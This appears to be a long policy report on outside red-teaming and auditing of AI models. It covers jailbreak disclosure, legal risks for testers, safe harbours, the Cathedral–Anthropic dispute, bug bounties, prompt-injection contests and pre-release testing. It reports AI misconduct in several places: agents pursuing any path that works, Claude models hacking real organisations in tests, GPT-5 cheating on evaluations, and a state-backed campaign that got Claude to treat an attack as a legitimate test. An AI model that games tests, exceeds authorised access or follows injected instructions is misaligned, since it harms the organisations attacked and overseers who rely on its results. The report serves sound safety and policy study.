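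Universal jailbreaks are hard to classify under this division. Transluce counts them as security vulnerabilities, but its definition requires a feasible fix, and Google and OpenAI doubt that one exists. These positions are compatible if "fix" means blocking a particular method, which a filter can often do, but they conflict if it means removing the underlying weakness. Jailbreaks of the open-weight model don't meet the definition in either sense, because the developer can't install a fix on copies that other people hold.

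Transluce's exceptions allow for this. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch, and it may tell developers more than it tells the public. Our researcher could similarly inform all three companies on the same day and set one publication date. The public version would include the models' names, the success rates, and each company's response, but leave out the working prompts. Customers could then judge which model to use, but other researchers would need private access to the prompts to check the result.

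## Are outside researchers legally free to test AI systems?

A researcher may break the developer's rules, or even the law, just by finding a jailbreak. The risk depends on where the model runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it on their own computer, where the developer can't watch or stop them, although the licence may set conditions. Testing a hosted chatbot normally requires an account, which the company can close.

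### What can happen to a tester

Terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, so a jailbreak may breach a contract. The company could sue, but suspending the account is much easier. Shayne Longpre, who led the work on FLARE-AI, says in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers fear losing their accounts and that this has happened in many cases. For example, Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to cut off users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, including the manager of Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI.

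Computer misuse law has harsher penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to access. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people break the second part by entering areas of a computer that are closed to them, but not by using open areas for a forbidden purpose. Under that ruling, a customer who merely asks a chatbot for something its terms prohibit probably commits no crime. Someone who makes an assistant open another customer's files is at greater legal risk. It is unclear whether a court would treat a model's trained refusal as closing off part of the computer.

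Companies can also sue under the act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating counts toward that total. Ten days of an engineer's time at $500 a day would be enough.

Section 1201 of US copyright law bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software. It can apply even to someone who copies nothing. A researcher who gets past a login check to study the software behind it might break this rule.

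| Possible consequence | Who can impose or seek it | Has it happened to good-faith testers of AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the account | The developer | Yes |
| Claim for breach of contract | The developer, in court | No well-known case |
| Computer misuse charge or claim | Prosecutors, or the developer in court | No well-known case |
| Claim or charge for circumvention | Copyright owners or others harmed, or prosecutors | No well-known case |

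OpenAI came fairly close to making a computer misuse claim in February 2024, when it told a court that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. The newspaper had shown that ChatGPT could repeat its articles, using prompts that OpenAI said broke its terms. But OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright lawsuit, not suing over the test. Researchers still have reason to take the risk of a lawsuit seriously, since Volkswagen got a court to delay a paper on its car keys.

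### Protections from governments

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer misuse charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges under state law, and the department can withdraw it at any time.

The policy also defines such research as looking for a security flaw or vulnerability, so someone testing a chatbot for racial bias might not qualify. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it by January 2026.

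The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, and one already covers security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported extending protection to AI safety research, but in October 2024 the Office rejected the request. It found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

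The refusal is less discouraging for researchers than it seems, because this reasoning implies that Section 1201 was not their main obstacle. An exemption also would not have restored anyone's account. But a researcher who must bypass an access control to look for bias still has no clear protection, and the next round of exemptions is not due until October 2027.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for people who find and report vulnerabilities. In the EU, protection depends on national law. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in 2025 gave legal protection to researchers who meet conditions such as reporting promptly and doing no more than necessary. These reforms are about computer security, so they more clearly help someone looking for a data leak than someone testing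 what a chatbot says.

### Protections from companies

A company can remove much of the legal risk by promising not to sue. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing, and companies' policies often discouraged it.

HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Its older safe harbour, introduced in 2022, covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". The new one covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it can protect people who test a model's safeguards or reliability, or look for unwanted outputs.

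Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts the framework makes three commitments:

- It exempts good-faith AI research from terms of service that would interfere with it, on a limited basis.
- It neither sues nor reports the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the system.
- If someone else sues, it takes steps to make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks.

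The research must aim to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to improve safety or security. Demanding payment before handing over findings, taking sensitive data unnecessarily, or copying a model to build a competitor may count as bad faith. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls.

HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection later. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne says they should look to common practice in security research, but its statement doesn't name an independent party to settle the dispute.

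HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the framework. Companies have to opt in to it, whereas new HackerOne programmes get the older safe harbour by default. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a rough count by the maker of a security tool, found the older safe harbour in 171 of 590 programmes (29%) in May 2026. The count covers only programmes visible to one researcher's account and doesn't show how many had adopted the AI version.

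Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbour field in its bug bounty rules of 7 May 2026 is blank. In those rules, Anthropic makes its own promise not to take legal action over research that it considers, "in our sole determination", to be a good-faith effort that follows the policy. This bug bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, although researchers can report them by email. Anthropic also authorises some jailbreak testing under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which invites researchers to test for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne.

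In its bounty rules, Anthropic also asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else until it confirms in writing that they may, but it sets no deadline for that confirmation. A researcher who publishes after 90 days without it could lose the promised protection. Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing, but a publication deadline puts little pressure on a company that can choose the date.

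### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's programme showed how uncertain the limits of authorised research can be. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' business software, not through Claude. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

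Cathedral says it worked under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and accessed as little data as possible. It also told the vendors about the weaknesses and has not named them publicly. Its draft report presented the result as a warning that ordinary business software could expose the most advanced AI companies.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral broke some of the programme's rules, did not disclose everything it had done and exaggerated the danger to national security. Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools. Cathedral's claim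 that it broke in within 12 hours could still be true if it counted only the successful attempt.

Part of the dispute may depend on whose systems Cathedral was allowed to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes anything that a service provider owns, operates or controls, even under an Anthropic web address. The bounty rules refer only to "Anthropic's systems". If the vulnerable tools ran on their vendors' computers, Cathedral would have needed the vendors' permission as well as Anthropic's, because a safe harbour binds only the organisation that gives it.

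The amount of data a researcher accesses matters too. Anthropic's rules tell researchers to exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to prove it exists, and not to read communications deliberately. A researcher may need to open one Slack message to prove that someone could read them, but hardly a hundred. Nobody has published a log of what Cathedral's agents opened, so outsiders can't tell whether they opened more than they needed to.

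AI agents make it harder to stay within such limits, because an agent told to find a way in may follow any path that works. For example, Chowdhary notes that in July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations during the company's own tests.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and concluded that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Both sides have an interest in how people see the incident, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has a reputation for security to protect. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic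 cut off access the same day.

There is no mention of a lawsuit in the published accounts. Cathedral could probably afford one, since it has raised $160 million and has contracts with three federal agencies. The same accusation of breaking the rules could be much more frightening for a student.

### Researchers who use AI to test other systems

Disclose.io, a project that promotes standard safe harbours, examined ten AI bills in seven American states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law by August, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. Disclose.io found that the bills regulate large developers and create no offences for researchers, but that none contains a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced AI model.

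A Michigan bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". If a company hires someone to test its network, that person might ask a model to help analyse the results. The model's developer can't easily check that the company gave permission, so the bill would give the developer another reason to have the model refuse.

Disclose.io labels this effect an inference. The laws apply to catastrophes, typically ones with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and ordinary security tests don't cause harm on that scale. Developers were also refusing such requests before legislators wrote the bills. Disclose.io is concerned that developers will restrict any ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, including those that defenders use every day.

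Connecticut's law handles outside testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, so a test with the owner's permission is not an attack, but the definition doesn't oblige a developer to help an authorised tester.

### How much the risk deters

In a survey of security researchers that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2016, 60% of respondents said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor to disclose a vulnerability. The survey predates chatbots and asked about disclosure rather than testing. Someone afraid to contact a vendor may still test its product and then keep quiet or publish anonymously.

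Evidence about AI comes mostly from people campaigning for protection. In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for safe harbours. The letter claimed that companies' policies "can chill independent evaluation", according to a summary by ARVA, an organisation that catalogues AI flaws and supported the letter. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) told US policymakers that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Longpre adds that less prominent researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at those companies.

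These accounts show that some researchers are worried, but not how many tests they have abandoned. Researchers publish many jailbreaks despite the terms of service, so the terms are far from a complete deterrent. They probably most deter people who don't have a university's lawyers behind them. Suppose a researcher sees a 2% chance of a dispute that would cost $50,000 in legal fees. The expected cost is $1,000, which is a strong reason not to test a system when the company pays nothing for the report.

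Developers have good reasons to want some control over outside testing. Testing a live service can expose other people's data or disrupt the service, and attackers can pretend to be researchers. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers working for the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*, they posed as cybersecurity staff and got the model to treat the attack as a legitimate test. An attacker and a researcher may send the same prompts, and an attack could succeed while the company works out who sent them.

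This is a better argument for suspending accounts than for threatening to sue. A breach of contract claim won't deter a state-backed hacker, and a safe harbour that requires good faith wouldn't protect one. A company can therefore promise not to sue honest researchers without giving up much security. Promising never to suspend their accounts would be riskier, but the company could offer a quick appeal.

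Registration can also help companies tell legitimate researchers from criminals, although a criminal could register too. Anthropic's bounty rules require testers to use a HackerOne email address for their accounts and to label their requests with their HackerOne name, which makes them easier to recognise and contact. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network itself and commissions their work, which takes some of them only five to ten hours a year. This gives OpenAI more control over its live systems, but also lets it choose who looks for its mistakes.

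## Do bug bounties and public contests find what developers missed?

A company that opens a bug bounty first decides which products and kinds of flaw are in scope. The company or a platform such as HackerOne then triages each report, which means checking whether the flaw is real, in scope and new. The company usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, and the reward normally depends on how much damage the flaw could do.

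A company that runs a bug bounty pays hunters mainly for the flaws they find, and little or nothing for searches that find none. This keeps bounties cheap, but it also leaves hunters to decide where to look.

### What bounties found in ordinary software

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome's programme had paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards and Firefox's about $570,000 in 190, according to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*. The average reward was therefore about $1,160 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. About a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in each browser during this period were reported through its bounty programme. Google and Mozilla both had their own security staff, so outsiders evidently found many vulnerabilities that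 the staff had not yet found.

Researchers estimated that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts to look for vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek. That range is very wide, and bounty payments don't include the cost of the staff who check the reports. Still, by 2020 running an average programme for a year cost a company less than hiring two more software engineers.

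Higher rewards seem to attract few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), one of whom worked at HackerOne, used the platform's data to estimate that a 1% rise in rewards brings only 0.1% to 0.2% more reports, so doubling rewards would bring 7% to 15% more. This is surprising because hunters surveyed for *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives* (2023) named money as the main benefit. But they also preferred programmes whose scope gave them a good chance of finding something. Higher rewards matter little to someone who doesn't expect to find a flaw, which may be why many hunters moved to other companies' code after the Glasswing firms began searching their own with a better tool.

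Adding people finds more bugs than asking the same people to look for longer. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. People run out of ideas, while a newcomer brings different skills and habits. A company's own testers presumably reach the same limit, however good they are.

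### Bounties for AI safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed results of an AI bounty. The bounty tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the company chose 405 people from 800 applicants, about 183 of whom actively took part. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

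Over two months and an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody answered all ten questions. Participants sent in 113 reports, nine of which answered more than six. But the filters being tested were too strict for a real product, since they also refused about 44% of ordinary requests.

The bounty found a mistake its designers had missed in the software around the filters. Users could still receive a short piece of an answer after a filter had flagged it, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading more than weaknesses in the filters.

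In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public jailbreak challenge with eight levels, each with one question. Someone passed all eight after an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort, according to a post by Anthropic's Jan Leike that The Decoder (2025) reproduces. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams passed all the levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and the other two combined several jailbreaks. The four teams shared $55,000.

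An open challenge lasting about a week produced a result that invited testers had not achieved in two months. The two efforts used different questions, and the filters may have been less strict in the open challenge, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from letting more people try.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's next generation of filters, which refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. The test had eight questions and again required at least half the score. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

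Other companies have published less. OpenAI's biology bounty has a similar design, but the company doesn't appear to have said how many people tried or succeeded. Its safety bounty pays up to $25,000 (GReverse, *OpenAI Puts $25K Bounty on Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026).

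Google started a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025, with a top reward of $20,000 before bonuses. It pays for flaws that make a product act against its user, for instance by leaking data, but not for jailbreaks. Google said at the time that it had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws over about two years. So outsiders were finding flaws, though the total doesn't show how serious they were.

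### What hours without a success can show

Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, once every h hours on average, and that the system and the people attacking it stay the same. The chance that N hours pass without one is

e^(−N/h)

and the chance that the next N hours bring at least one is 1 − e^(−N/h). The table applies this to the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first bounty.

| Average time between finds | Chance of none in 4,720 hours | Chance of at least one in the next 4,720 |
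|---|---|---|
| 1,600 hours | 5% | 95% |
| 4,720 hours | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 hours | 62% | 38% |
| 50,000 hours | 91% | 9% |

The bounty is good evidence that this group needed more than about 1,600 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, but it provides little evidence about which of the other rows is closest to the truth. Someone who began by thinking every rate of discovery equally likely should now expect a 50% chance of a universal jailbreak in the next 4,720 hours.

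The 4,720 hours is an estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The 1,700 hours in the later test are weaker evidence in this respect, because they make an average below about 570 hours unlikely but are consistent with any higher average. However, the later filters had to let nearly all ordinary requests through.

Later attacks may also be quite different from those in the bounty. If 10,000 users of a popular chatbot each spend half an hour on jailbreaks, they do more work in a day than the bounty's participants did in two months. They may use techniques that nobody had invented during the bounty, or AI tools that can run around the clock. Sharma and colleagues add that their participants got paid as soon as an answer reached half of full detail, so they had little reason to look for more powerful attacks, while a criminal might keep going.

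Counts of failed attempts have the same limits. In a public challenge in June 2026, about 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. Afterwards, Willison (2026) thought that developers' training was making such attacks much harder, but still advised against using agents where an attack could do irreversible damage. By the same arithmetic, 6,000 failures suggest that attempts like these succeed less than once in 2,000 tries. A scammer who sent a million emails of the same quality might still succeed up to 500 times, and a more skilled attacker could do better.

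### Public contests on AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs contests in which anyone can attack AI agents in simulated settings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped sponsor the two contests with the fullest results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second.

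| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first contest, participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They succeeded against every model on every forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in material that the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

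Participants in the second contest could attack only through hidden instructions, and in nearly every scenario an attack counted only if the agent's final answer didn't reveal it to the user. Some attacks still succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

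These rates don't measure the danger in ordinary use, because participants could read the agent's conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. A real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets one turn. An attacker who can adapt to the agent's replies might do better.

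Attacks that beat one model often worked on others, mostly weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues repeated 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The 2025 contest had shown a similar pattern.

A successful attack on the strongest model is therefore valuable to every other developer, but they may not get it. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on that company's models and on open-weight models, and only the British and American government institutes get the full set. So Anthropic's competitors don't receive the attacks on Opus that would probably work on their own models.

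### Thousands of successes, but how many weaknesses?

In the second contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but this may not mean that participants had many more flaws left to find. The organisers removed only exact copies, so they counted a successful attack again whenever someone changed a few words. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

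That participant also shows why a large crowd helps. If Gray Swan had picked ten of the 464 people at random, it would have had about a 2% chance of including this one. Others might have found the same method with more time, but nobody else did during the contest.

Counting rewordings as separate finds can mislead developers who train their models on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and the other found 4,282. After researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, new attacks hijacked the version trained on the larger one in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. With only 40 tasks, chance could explain that gap, but training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four set-ups the team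 tried. The researchers think this was at least partly because both tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the extra attacks added little to the training.

Contest rules can encourage the same habit. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes depended partly on the number of successes, although some awards went to whoever broke a model first. Developers would probably learn more if contests paid more for new methods, but someone would have to decide which methods are new.

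Contests still have an advantage over fixed tests because people adapt their attacks to each defence, a point made in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, helped to analyse the second contest. Gray Swan has repeated the contest with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to AI developer Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

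The newest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, ran until 2 November 2026 with $300,000 in prizes funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants attacked agents with the same surrounding software that customers use, which should make the results more realistic, but Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published any yet.

Contest participants are becoming harder to find. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that skilled participants in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. The most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking today's agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The company now offers beginners' challenges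 and training certificates. If fewer people can attack a system, few successful attacks in a contest may mean either that the system is safer or that the best attackers stayed away.

### Low rewards, secrecy and narrow rules

A bounty can be useful without outbidding criminals, because most researchers would not sell to them at any price. The reward only has to make an honest search worth their time. Critics of bounties point out that a flaw can be worth far more to a criminal than the bounty pays its finder. This objection is stronger for the few people who would sell to anyone, and they could also take the bounty and sell the flaw to a criminal before the developer fixes it.

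*Bug Bounty Program of Last Resort* (2021) proposes that a public body buy vulnerabilities at much higher prices. At $50,000 to $250,000 each, depending on severity, 81% of the medium, high and critical vulnerabilities of 2020 would have cost about $1.7 billion, well under 0.1% of the EU's annual output. But if Sridhar and Ng are right that higher rewards bring few extra reports, much of the money would go to people who would have reported for less.

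Secrecy terms are a more serious problem for the public. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and so do the vetted testers in Gray Swan's private contests, where companies sometimes provide models without their usual safeguards. Keeping working jailbreaks private makes sense, but keeping the success rate private is harder to justify. A company that runs its own bounty can choose to publish only flattering results. Dziemian and colleagues named each model and published its results, but released only 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model.

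Narrow rules can also hide weaknesses. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty aimed only at a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also have shown gaps in the protection. Anthropic reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable answers for nearly all of them. It also paid for partial success, with larger rewards for more questions answered, and spent $95,000 in total. The partial results are in the paper, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily think the filters stopped everything.

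### Too many reports

AI tools have made it very easy to write a report that looks convincing. Suppose a company spends $100 checking each report. If it receives 100 reports a month and 20 describe real flaws, checking costs $500 per real flaw. If AI raises the total to 1,000 reports, 40 of which describe real flaws, the cost rises to $2,500 per real flaw. The company learns of twice as many flaws, but each report may wait much longer to be checked.

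GitHub changed its bounty for this reason. It first asked hunters to build a working demonstration before submitting anything, and told them it valued one well-researched finding more than ten speculative ones. It then split the programme in two for reports made from 27 July (GitHub, 2026).

| Severity | Public reward | Reward for invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
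| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level; a critical flaw had previously earned $20,000 to more than $30,000. Researchers qualify for the better-paid VIP tier with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers without a good record on HackerOne can make up to four submissions while they establish one.

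The limit on submissions will probably shorten the queue more than the lower pay will. Sridhar and Ng estimate that halving rewards would reduce reports by only 7% to 13%, though their data come from before AI could write reports, when each one took real work. Someone who can produce a hundred reports in an afternoon may still submit them for a $250 reward.

GitHub's scheme could make its bounties less effective by discouraging newcomers, who are the most likely to look where nobody has looked before. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw now earns a third of what an established researcher would get for the same report. GitHub could reduce that risk with the discretionary bonuses it has kept for exceptional reports. It has also sensibly not banned AI, since some AI-assisted reports are very good.

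Contests can handle large numbers of submissions more easily. In Gray Swan's second contest, participants submitted more than 67,000 attacks for judging, and in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program could check directly whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A company could check reports about its AI agents the same way, by running each submitted attack in a simulated account before anyone reads it. Automatic checking would be harder for jailbreaks, because the judge has to decide how dangerous a piece of text is, and participants in Anthropic's bounty learned to fool that kind of judge.

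## What can outside testers and auditors see, and what have they found?

Bounty hunters and contest participants attack whatever the company gives them access to. Some developers also show outsiders things that customers never see, such as a model without its filters or the company's internal records. Some of these outsiders test a model, often before its release, while others audit what the developer says about security and safety. Testing and auditing need different evidence, because a tester who can't find a jailbreak has learned something about the model but can't tell from that whether the company watches for misuse as it says it does.

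The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how large developers use outsiders. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outsiders can examine a model with their own methods, supply expertise the developer lacks, or confirm the developer's work.

Confirmation comes closest to auditing. An outsider might rerun a test, which can expose a scoring mistake or a result that depends on the exact wording of a prompt. Another might review the test's design, for instance to check whether questions about germs measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. A third might examine the developer's reasoning from the test results to the release decision. None of these checks is enough alone, since even a perfect rerun of a badly designed test gives the same misleading result.

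### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What a tester can find | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks that any user could cause | Whether the product behaves as the company says |
| The model without its safeguards | Dangerous abilities that refusals and filters normally hide | How much the company's safety claims depend on those safeguards |
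| The model's reasoning and internal workings | Cheating on tests, or deliberately poor performance | Whether the company's test results mean what it says they mean |
| Company records and staff | Weak internal monitoring and faults in unreleased systems | Whether safeguards run where the company says they do, and how it makes decisions |

Testing only the public product may not reveal how much its safety depends on filters. Suppose one chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter catches 99% of the dangerous answers it does give. One dangerous request in 1,000 succeeds. A second chatbot refuses nothing, but its filter catches 99.9% of dangerous answers, so the same share of requests succeeds. A customer can't tell the two products apart. But if the filters stop working, the first chatbot answers a tenth of dangerous requests and the second answers all of them.

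Filters can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report from a security professional's point of view, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

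The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also change how a tester interprets a result. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Test scores alone could have misled METR, since cheating raises them and deliberate underperformance lowers them. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in the results, but only as far as it could trust OpenAI's answers.

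Some weaknesses are visible only from inside a company. In 2026 METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it was on and before 21 July. No bounty hunter could have reported these, because customers never use the agents or the monitoring system. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the exercise and reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

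### What government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, have tested several companies' models before or soon after release. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI's engineers found two ordinary software vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless. The engineers then combined the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

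Ordinary security testers might have stopped after finding the two software vulnerabilities, and testers who examined only the model might have missed them. The repair was quick partly because there was faulty software to correct, which is rarely true of a jailbreak.

The British institute mainly tested safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it models that did not refuse requests and prototypes of the safeguards, and let it switch off some layers of protection while it attacked others. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its software or retrain its filters. Anthropic gave both governments' testers early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because blocking only that method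 would have left similar attacks possible.

These accounts come from the two companies, which had reason to choose examples that ended in a fix. The accounts also don't say how many hours the testers spent in total, so readers can't calculate the rate at which testers found problems.

The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was taking longer. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and some developers' safeguards were much weaker than others'.

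Hours of human work may also become a less useful measure as attacks are automated. Early in 2026, researchers at the institute described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for some of the best-protected models. It needed little human help, but it set off the filters many times before it succeeded. A company therefore has a good chance of stopping the attack if it notices thousands of blocked requests from one source, but could miss it if it judges each request separately.

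Stronger safeguards make short tests less informative. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak once every seven hours on average, the chance of finding none in a 40-hour week is about 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's bounty. If the next model takes 40 times as long, an average of 280 hours, the chance of finding none in the same week is 87%. That clean result would partly reflect a model that is harder to attack, but seven people working through the same week would still have a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak. A developer that gives outsiders the same few days with every new model will probably get cleaner and cleaner reports, partly because the tests have become too short.

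### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Testers can examine a model thoroughly and still learn little about the company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company. It defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would check the developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

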